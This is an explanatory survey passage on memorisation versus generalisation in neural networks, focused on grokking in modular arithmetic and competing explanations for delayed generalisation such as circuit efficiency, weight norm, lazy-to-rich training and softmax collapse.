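When all labels are correct, Feldman's bound is

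expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong

where τ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. Take 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten classes, a learner that merely guesses the labels of singletons gets nine in ten of them wrong. This puts its error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

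The average memorisation score is linked to the gap between training and evaluation accuracy, so if training accuracy is perfect, a higher average score means lower evaluation accuracy. But a learner that does not store rare examples also has lower training accuracy, so its average score can fall even though, by Feldman's argument, its predictions on new data get worse.

Storing a wrong label can still help if it is the best available guess about a rare group. If the group is well represented, the other examples reveal the correct label, so storing the wrong one is useless or harmful. This is the case for the equation 2 + 4 = 3. In general, the long-tail argument gives no reason to memorise in modular arithmetic, because all equations are equally common and one rule covers them all. The argument is more plausible for photographs and text, though the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via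 Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training set, and estimated each image's score by comparing the networks trained on it with those trained without it. Exact scores would have required millions of training runs.

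On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing these images lowered evaluation accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorised training images that strongly affected accuracy on a particular evaluation image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When they trained without the memorised images in these pairs, evaluation accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 evaluation images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop in accuracy.

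Part of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. The pairs with the strongest effects were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so the evaluation set partly tested recall of training images. But over 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these showed similar-looking things from different series.

In a further test, Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of the network, using fixed features from a network that had seen the whole training set. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the entire network. This suggests that most of the memorisation is in the learned features rather than in the last layer.

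### A rule and its exceptions in one network

Learner C stores an exception and applies a rule, so memorisation and generalisation are not opposites by definition. Whether training produces such learners is an empirical and mathematical question. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies it in a setting simple enough to solve. The paper's everyday example is the English past tense, where a speaker needs both the rule behind "jumped" and the exception "went".

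In the model, each input is a list of d random numbers. A hidden rule labels most training examples +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers. The remaining share, ε, are "facts", with labels chosen at random. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts, so during training they are label noise. But to succeed, the learner must both apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the labels of the facts.

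A linear classifier can't do both well, however strongly one regularises it. Kernel methods, which base their predictions on the similarity ρ between a new input and each training input, can do better. For this analysis, a broad class of them reduces to the similarity function

K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

The similarity ρ between two different random inputs has a magnitude of about 1/√d. With d = 10,000, the first term is about 0.01a and the second about 0.0001b. When an input is compared with itself, ρ is 1 and the second term is b. The method can therefore use the first term for the rule and the second to correct its answers on individual facts, with almost no effect on other inputs. The weak features in the example of harmless overfitting worked in much the same way.

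With 10% facts, squared-error loss and about 2.2 training examples per dimension, the best ratio a/b is about 1.06. At that ratio, the method reproduces every fact and gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong, which is the lowest error that any choice of a, b and regularisation can give. The best possible predictor of any kind gets 20.1% wrong. If b is larger, the method still stores the facts but learns the rule less well. Making a larger means the method needs regularisation to learn the rule equally well, and it then loses some of the facts.

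Storing the facts may still increase error when data are plentiful. As the number of training examples per dimension, α, grows, the error of these kernel methods falls only as 1/√α, while the best possible error falls as 1/α. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can store the facts and also match the faster rate.

Farné and colleagues also tested trained networks on photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels given to 1,228 automobiles among the 6,144 training images. After training a four-layer convolutional network, they froze its features and refitted the last layer with different amounts of regularisation. The version that did best on new cats and dogs still reproduced every automobile label. With untrained random features, the version that did best on cats and dogs failed to reproduce a substantial share of the automobile labels.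 They do not know how training produces features that support both tasks, and they do not attribute the difference to depth alone. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* reports that networks can also both memorise and generalise in modular arithmetic, even when many of the training labels are wrong.

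## The clearest late fall: networks trained on modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic is the best place to check whether a late fall in evaluation loss marks the learning of a rule, because researchers know the rule, can list every possible question and can use networks small enough to analyse in detail. After Power and colleagues reported the late improvement, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed how such a network computes its answers and when in training it starts to compute them that way.

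### The division run

The best-known run is on division modulo 97, where x/y means the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 3/2 is 50, because 50 × 2 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97. Since y cannot be 0, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, and a random half made up the training set. The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input symbols).

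Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. The network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Evaluation accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000, after about 100,000 passes through the training set. Evaluation loss rose from about step 100 and began to fall at about the time evaluation accuracy began to improve. Accuracy hardly changed while the loss was rising, so the network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

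Power and colleagues chose the settings for this run to show how late the improvement can begin. They left out weight decay and trained for ten times as long as usual. In tests on another task, weight decay more than halved the training data needed, compared with most other changes to the procedure.

### How much data, and which operation

The long delay was typical of all the operations the networks learned, but only when the training set was close to the smallest from which they could generalise. With more data, evaluation accuracy rose sooner after training accuracy.

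Power and colleagues measured how the amount of data affected training on a different task, combining permutations of five objects. The 120 permutations give 14,400 equations. When the training set contained 25 to 30% of these, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to 99% evaluation accuracy by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the median time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

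For some operations, the networks did not improve late in training. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 failed to generalise within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the equations in the training set. Power and colleagues conclude that these networks had merely memorised their data. A longer run might have led to generalisation, but a perfect training score and a poor evaluation score do not guarantee a late improvement.

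Nanda and colleagues found that networks learning addition modulo 113 generalised late only in a similarly narrow range of training set sizes. The delay appeared when they trained on 30 to 50% of the table. With 60% or more they generalised at once, and with 10 or 20% they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 401, 30% of the table was enough to remove the delay. Nanda and Lieberum had published an early version of this work as a blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). In a later comment on the post, Nanda called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" and warned against treating it as a key to how language models learn.

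### Addition as rotation

Division and addition have similar structures in modular arithmetic. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so dividing one by another means subtracting their exponents, which wrap round at 96. Because the symbols have no internal structure, dividing non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task for a network as subtracting modulo 96. Power and colleagues found that division and subtraction needed about the same amount of data. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition and saw the numbers arranged in a circle.

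Nanda and colleagues explained the circle. They trained a transformer with a single layer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, or about 3,830 of its 12,769 equations. They used weight decay, and each epoch was a single step. The network soon fitted its training set, and evaluation accuracy approached 100% after around 10,000 epochs. The finished network adds a and b as follows:

1. The embedding turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. Each number thus becomes a point on a circle.
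2. The middle of the network combines the two points using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This has its highest value, 1, when c is a + b modulo 113.
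4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the results, with some weighting, to get the logit of c.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, after dropping full turns, 100 has an angle of 140.2° and 20 has an angle of 172.0°. These add up to 312.2°, which is the angle for 7. In step 2, the cosine of the sum is (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139) = 0.672, the same as the cosine for 7. The network needs no separate operation to wrap round at 113, because a full turn doesn't change a point's position.

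One frequency is not enough, though. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 sits only about three degrees from the right one and scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate them:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
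| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

With equal weights on the five frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores higher than 2.59. This lead of 2.41 is the same for every sum, because a candidate's score depends only on how far it is from the right answer. Larger weights increase the lead and lower the loss.

### Testing the explanation

To test whether the waves in the weights affect the answers, Nanda and colleagues also intervened in the network. When they removed every part of the logits except those at the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. They then blocked the ten directions that carry information to the output layer, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers.

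A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the logits. The network doesn't appear to need the remaining 5%, since removing the other frequencies improves its answers.

Four more runs from different random starting weights gave the same result. Each network learned its own set of three or four frequencies. Removing everything except those frequencies improved the network's performance, while removing the frequencies themselves made it worse than chance.

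### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for the same mechanism in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms.

Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the parts of the logits that express the rule at the key frequencies. If it is low, the rule already works, whatever the rest of the network adds to the output.

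Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues expected a memorised solution to be spread over all frequencies, so removing five would raise its loss only slightly. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network depends on the rule even for equations it has trained on.

With these measures, they divided the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Evaluation loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
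|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the usual curves show almost no change. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) calls this the plateau phase and describes both training and evaluation performance as stagnating. Yet the rule was forming throughout, and the network was increasingly using it to produce its training answers. This gradual progress is evidence against the idea that the network searches at random until it happens to find a solution.

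The network can contain the rule without a fall in evaluation loss because what is left of the memorised solution adds noise to the logits on unseen equations. Suppose the rule puts the right answer's logit 5 above all the others, and the memorised part adds a random amount to each of the 113 logits. If these amounts have a standard deviation of 5, the largest addition to a wrong answer is typically about 12.5, so a wrong answer usually has the highest logit. If the standard deviation shrinks to 1, the largest addition is about 2.5, and the right answer nearly always has the highest logit, although the rule is no stronger than before. Nanda and colleagues saw the same effect in the real network. Partway through training, deleting everything but the key frequencies raised its accuracy.

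In all five runs, memorisation was over by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied. The squared weights shrank during circuit formation and shrank faster during cleanup, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to weight decay. When they removed weight decay without adding other regularisation, their networks never generalised and excluded loss did not rise. There are several competing explanations for why the change takes so long.

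### From the curve to the rule

These results support three of the four steps in the usual inference far better than a loss curve can.

The fall in evaluation loss here reflected better prediction. Accuracy on all the withheld equations rose to nearly 100%, so the fall cannot have come from a lucky sample or from better-calibrated confidence in the same wrong answers.

Claims that a network has learned the rule usually rest on high accuracy alone. Nanda and colleagues also identified the computation this network used, showed that it gives the right answer for any a and b, and destroyed the network's performance by removing it. A partial regularity such as a + b = b + a would not have passed these tests.

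The main evidence that the rule replaced memorisation is the rise in excluded loss. At the end of the memorisation phase, the network could answer its training equations without the key frequencies. Later it could not, so whatever had produced those answers was no longer enough on its own. Contrary to the usual account, the rule was largely in place before evaluation loss fell. That fall came as the remains of the old solution disappeared.

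The evidence on memorisation is weaker. Nanda and colleagues inferred a memorised solution because the early network had low training loss and high evaluation loss and did not yet use the key frequencies. They did not find a lookup table in it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this early stage in a smaller network trained on three quarters of the addition table modulo 23. It describes the memorising network as a distorted version of the later solution, in which many frequencies grow at once within each neuron. Training then strengthens one frequency per neuron, and weight decay removes the rest. On this account, memorisation and the rule are less separate than the two progress measures suggest.

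The memorising network of He and colleagues also gave the right answer to b + a whenever a + b was in the training set, but failed on all other withheld equations. It got the reversed equations right because it adds the representations of the two inputs before doing anything else, so it cannot tell a + b from b + a. With three quarters of the table in the training set, about 72% of the withheld equations are reversed versions of training equations.

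A network can also learn a rule and keep what it memorised. Power and colleagues gave some training equations wrong answers and found that up to 1,000 of them had little effect on generalisation, although every network fitted its whole training set at some point. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition with 10% of the training labels randomised. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the labels and got every withheld equation wrong. With a little weight decay, it generalised and still reproduced the random labels. With five times as much, it generalised but no longer reproduced them.

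### Later confirmations and qualifications

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, also found signs of the rule inside networks that still fail on withheld equations. They trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and, at intervals, fitted a new output layer to each network's internal features, using only the training equations. The new layer reached 90% evaluation accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. Between those two points, training loss varied by less than 8%. Unlike in the usual setup, the weights moved by steps of fixed length, however small the gradient, and training loss levelled off above zero.

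Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, repeated the transformer experiment with addition modulo 97. Of their 30 runs, 29 reached 95% evaluation accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000, although all of them had fitted the training set by step 250. Before the transition, each weight matrix needed at least 27 to 53 independent directions to keep the outputs roughly unchanged. Afterwards it needed only 8 to 13, about the number expected from four to six frequencies with two directions each. This fits the idea of a cleanup, but one of the main weight matrices simplified fastest about 900 steps after evaluation accuracy had reached 95%, too late to have caused the improvement.

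Networks trained on modular addition do not all learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock. They describe another, the Pizza, in networks trained on addition modulo 59. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the line. The method fails when a and b are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles. In one such network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

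Which method a network learns depends on its width and on the strength of its attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that can multiply information from the two inputs. Some networks use neither method. Although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers with 100% evaluation accuracy had embeddings that passed a strict test for circularity. The share was 6 to 12% in networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Perfect evaluation accuracy therefore does not show which method a network uses.

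McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders on division by 7 and by 13 identify it modulo 91. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, as frequency 14 does with 7, 15 and 23 in the example above, and together the frequencies identify one. They prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks follow this pattern. If they are right, the disagreement is about how networks carry out the rule, and the evidence that networks learn a rule is stronger than any single circuit would provide.

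None of this directly explains the division run, because Nanda and colleagues studied different networks. They trained theirs with weight decay and found that the networks did not generalise without some form of regularisation. Power and colleagues' network generalised without weight decay, after far more passes through its data. It may have learned a similar rule, but the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues describe relies on weight decay.

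These progress measures also require researchers to know the rule in advance. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts restricted and excluded loss to a different task, which works because the right answers form a fixed checkerboard pattern on a 48 × 48 grid. For addition, Nanda and colleagues had to identify the key frequencies in the finished network before they could trace them back through training. They could show afterwards that the rule had been forming for thousands of epochs, but they had no general way to predict when evaluation loss would fall.

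## Why evaluation loss falls so long after training loss

An explanation of the late fall must account for why training moves a network towards the rule when a memorised solution already fits the training set, and why the move takes so long. Nanda and colleagues' measurements show the rule forming on the plateau before evaluation loss falls, but not what causes this or determines how fast it happens. Researchers have proposed that the rule may need a smaller weight norm than the stored answers, that the weights may start too large and shrink slowly, that the network's features may take a long time to change, or that rounding errors may hold up learning.

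Bertolotti and Cazzola list further evidence against the idea that the network finds the rule by random search. It comes from a task called sparse parity, where the network must work out whether a few relevant bits in a string contain an odd or an even number of ones. If the search were random, some starting weights should have led to the answer much sooner and training several copies side by side should have saved time, but neither happened.

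### Circuit efficiency

After a network gets every training answer right, larger logits still lower its cross-entropy loss, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights that produce those logits. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. A network can contain two circuits that both get the training examples right, one by memorising them and the other by applying a general rule. If the rule circuit is more efficient, the network can keep the same training loss with a smaller weight norm by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one, and gradient descent with weight decay moves it in that direction. Evaluation loss falls late because the rule circuit takes longer to learn than the memorising circuit.

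To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation from two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. The first table was right everywhere, while the second was right on the training examples but confidently wrong elsewhere. When the first table was more efficient but slower to learn, its strength began to grow at about step 2,500, and evaluation loss fell late. When the first table was less efficient, evaluation loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, evaluation loss fell together with training loss.

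The rule's advantage depends on the amount of data, because a table needs a new entry for every training example and the rule does not. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rule needs a squared weight norm of 1,000 to score right answers well above wrong ones, and that a table needs 0.5 for each equation it stores. The table then needs a smaller norm than the rule until the training set reaches 2,000 equations, and a larger one beyond that. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two norms are equal the critical dataset size.

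In experiments on addition modulo 113, some networks were trained on random labels, which they could only memorise. As the training set grew, these networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same logits. Networks that had learned the rule needed the same norm whatever the size of the training set. The required norm varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than networks that had learned the rule.

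If the account is right, a network should also lose the rule when its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. The networks already got every example in the subset right, but their evaluation accuracy collapsed to near zero if the subset was below a certain size and stayed high if it was larger. Varma and colleagues call this collapse ungrokking. They had also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, since it penalises both circuits alike, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. These results are good evidence for the account, because it is hard to see why a network that merely needed time to find the rule would later lose it.

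Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and the network might end up with middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this outcome semi-grokking and looked for it in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training equations, or 12 to 16% of the table. At least six runs ended that way, and one example settled at 83% evaluation accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. This is modest support for the theory, especially as it also allowed for one circuit to dominate. The long runs suggest that Nanda and colleagues' networks with 20% of the table, which had not generalised after 40,000 epochs, may just have needed more training.

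The account's main gap is that it relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their division run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may also tend towards efficient circuits even without weight decay. They also do not explain why the rule is slower to learn.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tests the role of speed directly by measuring how many epochs a transformer needs to generalise on modular division, and how many it needs to fit random labels with the same information content. Small transformers generalised faster than they could memorise, and showed no delay. As the transformers grew, memorisation time fell faster than generalisation time, and a consistent delay appeared near the size at which the two times were equal. Across ten prime moduli, the rank correlation between this predicted size and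 the observed one was 0.99, although the observed size was typically about a third smaller.

The paper extrapolates from these measurements to predict that, for moduli above about 168, no network size should show a delay in every run. None did at 193, 197 or 199, but there were five exceptions between 173 and 191. The results support the idea of a race between memorising the data and learning the rule. But a network learning division may also be memorising at the same time, so the measured generalisation time does not isolate how long the rule takes to learn.

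### Weight norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, relate the delay to the norm of all the weights together. They trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded both losses at the end. Training loss plotted against the norm is L-shaped. It is high when the norm is too small for the network to fit the data and near zero at all larger norms. Evaluation loss is U-shaped, with its minimum in a limited range of norms that they call the Goldilocks zone.

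A network that starts with too large a norm quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits the training set. There the L is flat and the U is high, so training loss gives the network almost no push towards smaller norms. Weight decay has to do the work. If w₀ is the starting norm and w* is the norm at which the network generalises, the number of steps is about

t = ln(w₀/w*) / (ηλ)

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. If the norm has to halve, this takes about 700 steps at Power and colleagues' usual settings and about 70,000 with a hundredth of their weight decay.

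Liu and colleagues first tested this on a network that learned to imitate another network. When they doubled the initial weights, the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, while the time to reach 95% evaluation accuracy was inversely proportional to it. When they halved the initial weights, the network generalised quickly regardless of weight decay.

Liu and colleagues then produced a delay on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on which networks normally generalise at once. They kept only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and multiplied the initial weights by a constant greater than 1. The network fitted the training images quickly, but its evaluation accuracy improved much later. On algorithmic tasks, they almost removed the delay by keeping the weight norm small. These experiments are more informative than a correlation between norm and accuracy,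 because the researchers changed the norm themselves. But larger initial weights also change how a network learns, so the norm may not be the direct cause.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes the shrinking more precisely. A large network can fit its training data with many settings of its weights, which together form a surface of zero loss. Near this surface, the gradient of the training loss is almost perpendicular to it, so the gradient causes almost no movement along the surface. Weight decay moves the network along the surface in the direction that reduces its norm fastest.

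A model with two weights illustrates how weight decay can improve predictions after the model fits its training data. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on one example, 1 + 1 = 2, starting from weights of −1 and 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to about 0 and 2, so the model fits its example but outputs 10 for 3 + 5. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example, and the pair with the smallest norm is 1 and 1, which is ordinary addition. The model fits the example in about ten steps, but weight decay takes a few hundred more to bring the weights close to 1 and 1.

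Musat proves the general result for smooth networks with squared-error loss, in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay. In small networks trained on modular addition, the weight updates matched the predicted direction most closely as the networks began to generalise. The theorem explains why the weight norm falls, but not why a smaller norm should mean better predictions. It also does not directly cover cross-entropy loss, which is never zero at finite weights.

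Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, offers a broader test. Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers in 384 configurations on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% evaluation accuracy within 150,000 steps. The number of steps they took was roughly proportional to

H^−0.27 × D^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

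where H is the network's width and D is the share of the table in the training set. This formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

If the time to generalise depended only on how slowly the weights shrink, ten times as much weight decay should cut it to a tenth. In Kataria's fitted formula, it falls only to between a quarter and a fifth. The method may explain part of the discrepancy, because the time includes the initial fitting of the training set, and the formula leaves out runs that had not generalised by step 150,000, most of which had weak decay.

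The amount of data has a much larger effect. Doubling it cuts the time to about a quarter. This fits the circuit-efficiency account, in which more data makes memorisation less efficient. It is also consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that more data widens the Goldilocks zone. Kataria's description of generalisation as "structurally suppressed" when λ is below 1 is too strong, because somewhat under 60% of the runs with λ = 0.1 still generalised.

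The effect of network size varies more between studies. Kataria's largest network has almost ten times as many weights as the smallest, which cuts the time by about a third. For the same increase in size, the formula fitted to the transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* gives a twelvefold reduction.

Kataria also tracked the norm in 14 runs with a clear delay. It fell in all of them, typically to 42% of its value at the end of memorisation. Networks whose norms shrank faster generalised sooner, but the norm at the end of memorisation did not predict when a network would generalise (the correlation was 0.06).

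Other results are harder to reconcile with the weight-norm account. Mehendale and Chopra trained a network with one hidden layer and squared-error loss, and it generalised without weight decay. It reached 95% evaluation accuracy at about step 12,700 with no decay and about step 13,400 with a decay of 0.1. The delay between fitting the training data and generalising was short, however, since training accuracy reached 98% only around step 8,000. Bertolotti and Cazzola cite experiments in which networks generalised late even with negative weight decay, which makes the weights larger. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the correlation between norm and late generalisation is well established but the causal link is unclear.

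### From lazy to rich training

A network can fit its training data almost without changing its internal features. For small changes in the weights w from their starting values w₀, its output on an input x is approximately

f(w₀, x) + gradient of f at w₀ · (w − w₀)

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that evaluation loss falls late when a network first fits the training set with features that suit the task badly, and learns better ones only later. In the first phase, called lazy training, the network stays close to a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at the start of training. In the later phase, called rich training, the features themselves change.

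Multiplying the network's output by a constant α controls how lazy training is. When α is large, a small change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit the data before its features have changed much.

Kumar and colleagues' main experiment uses a task they can analyse mathematically. Each input is a list of D random numbers, and the target is half the square of a weighted sum of them. To predict well, the network has to find the weights. With fixed features, it would need on the order of D²/(2ε) examples, where ε measures how well the initial features suit the task. If it can learn features, it needs only on the order of D. For D = 100 and ε = 1, that is about 5,000 examples with fixed features and about 100 with learned ones. They expected a late fall in evaluation loss for training sets between these two sizes, where the lazy fit, which relies on the initial features,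 would fail on new inputs but the network could still find a better solution by learning features.

Two-layer networks behaved as expected under plain gradient descent without weight decay. Training loss fell first and evaluation loss much later, while the weight norm rose. A larger α lengthened the delay and a small α removed it. With a very large α, the final predictions were poor because the network never learned suitable features. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained on modular arithmetic. They also report that changing α alone can gradually remove the delay in the type of one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

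These results suggest another explanation for the MNIST experiment. Larger initial weights make training lazier, so the network may have generalised late because its features changed slowly rather than because its norm shrank slowly. A larger α also makes training lazier and delays generalisation, but it doesn't change the initial norm, so laziness explains more of the evidence than the norm does.

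*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) gives proofs for networks with large initial weights and weak decay. According to Bertolotti and Cazzola's summary of the paper, under certain conditions a network stays lazy for a time proportional to (ln α)/λ, where α is now the scale of the initial weights. Doubling the weight decay halves this time, while doubling the initial weights only adds a constant to it. Liu and colleagues' formula has the same form, so we can't use these delays to tell the two explanations apart.

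Bertolotti and Cazzola find little direct evidence against a lazy early phase, but point out that the account explains little about why the network generalises after leaving that phase. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested different initial scales, but the test was inconclusive because only five comparisons gave usable results. Another difficulty for the account is the finding by He and colleagues that many frequencies already grow in each neuron during memorisation, so the features are not fixed even at that stage.

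### Growing logits and rounding errors

The gradient of cross-entropy never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but it can in a computer because numbers have limited precision. Most networks use float32, a format with about seven significant digits.

1. Before applying softmax, the software subtracts the largest logit from all the others. If the right answer has the largest logit, it then contributes exactly 1 to the sum in the softmax formula.
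2. All the wrong answers together contribute exp(−m), where m is the right answer's lead over the rest combined. At a lead of about 16.6, this is roughly 0.00000006.
3. Adding so small a number to 1 in float32 gives exactly 1. The network's probability for the right answer becomes 1, its loss becomes 0 and the push on the right logit disappears.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this Softmax Collapse. They trained networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113 and counted the training examples affected at each epoch. With a moderately large training set, evaluation accuracy began to rise but stopped when the collapse set in. With a smaller set, the collapse came before any improvement. Computing the softmax in float64, which has about 16 significant digits, postponed the collapse and let accuracy rise further. Deliberately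 setting the gradients for the right answers to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way.

The logits grow this large because, once every training answer is right, scaling them up lowers the loss without changing any answer. In a network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every logit by c to the power of L. Prieto and colleagues found that, after the network had fitted its training set, the updates pointed increasingly in the direction that scales up the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. They argue that this scaling causes the delay, and that the resulting rounding errors can stop learning altogether.

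They tested each of the account's two parts with a separate fix. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, which is x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. For logits of 20 and −20, the exponentials differ by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷, while the StableMax values differ by a factor of 441. With 40% of the addition table and no weight decay, networks with ordinary softmax stayed at chance on the evaluation set. Networks with StableMax generalised, though still late. Their weight norm rose substantially as they did, so a falling norm is not necessary for a late improvement.

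The second fix, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights and so would only scale them. This eliminated the delay, and a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% evaluation accuracy within 400 steps without weight decay. The result is strong evidence that scaling contributes to the delay, but it doesn't clearly separate the effect of scaling from that of the norm, because Liu and colleagues' fixed-norm experiment also prevented the weights from growing and almost removed the delay.

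StableMax changes both the loss function and the rounding, so either might have caused the improvement. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) isolates the rounding by keeping the ordinary loss but rearranging the calculation so that the computer never adds the tiny term to 1 before using it. With weight decay, on addition modulo 31, all five runs reached 100% evaluation accuracy, compared with an average of 94% with the standard calculation. They also generalised faster, though still after a delay.

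They also trained networks without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard calculation, evaluation accuracy reached 61% and then dropped to 23% when training loss spiked. With the corrected calculation, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

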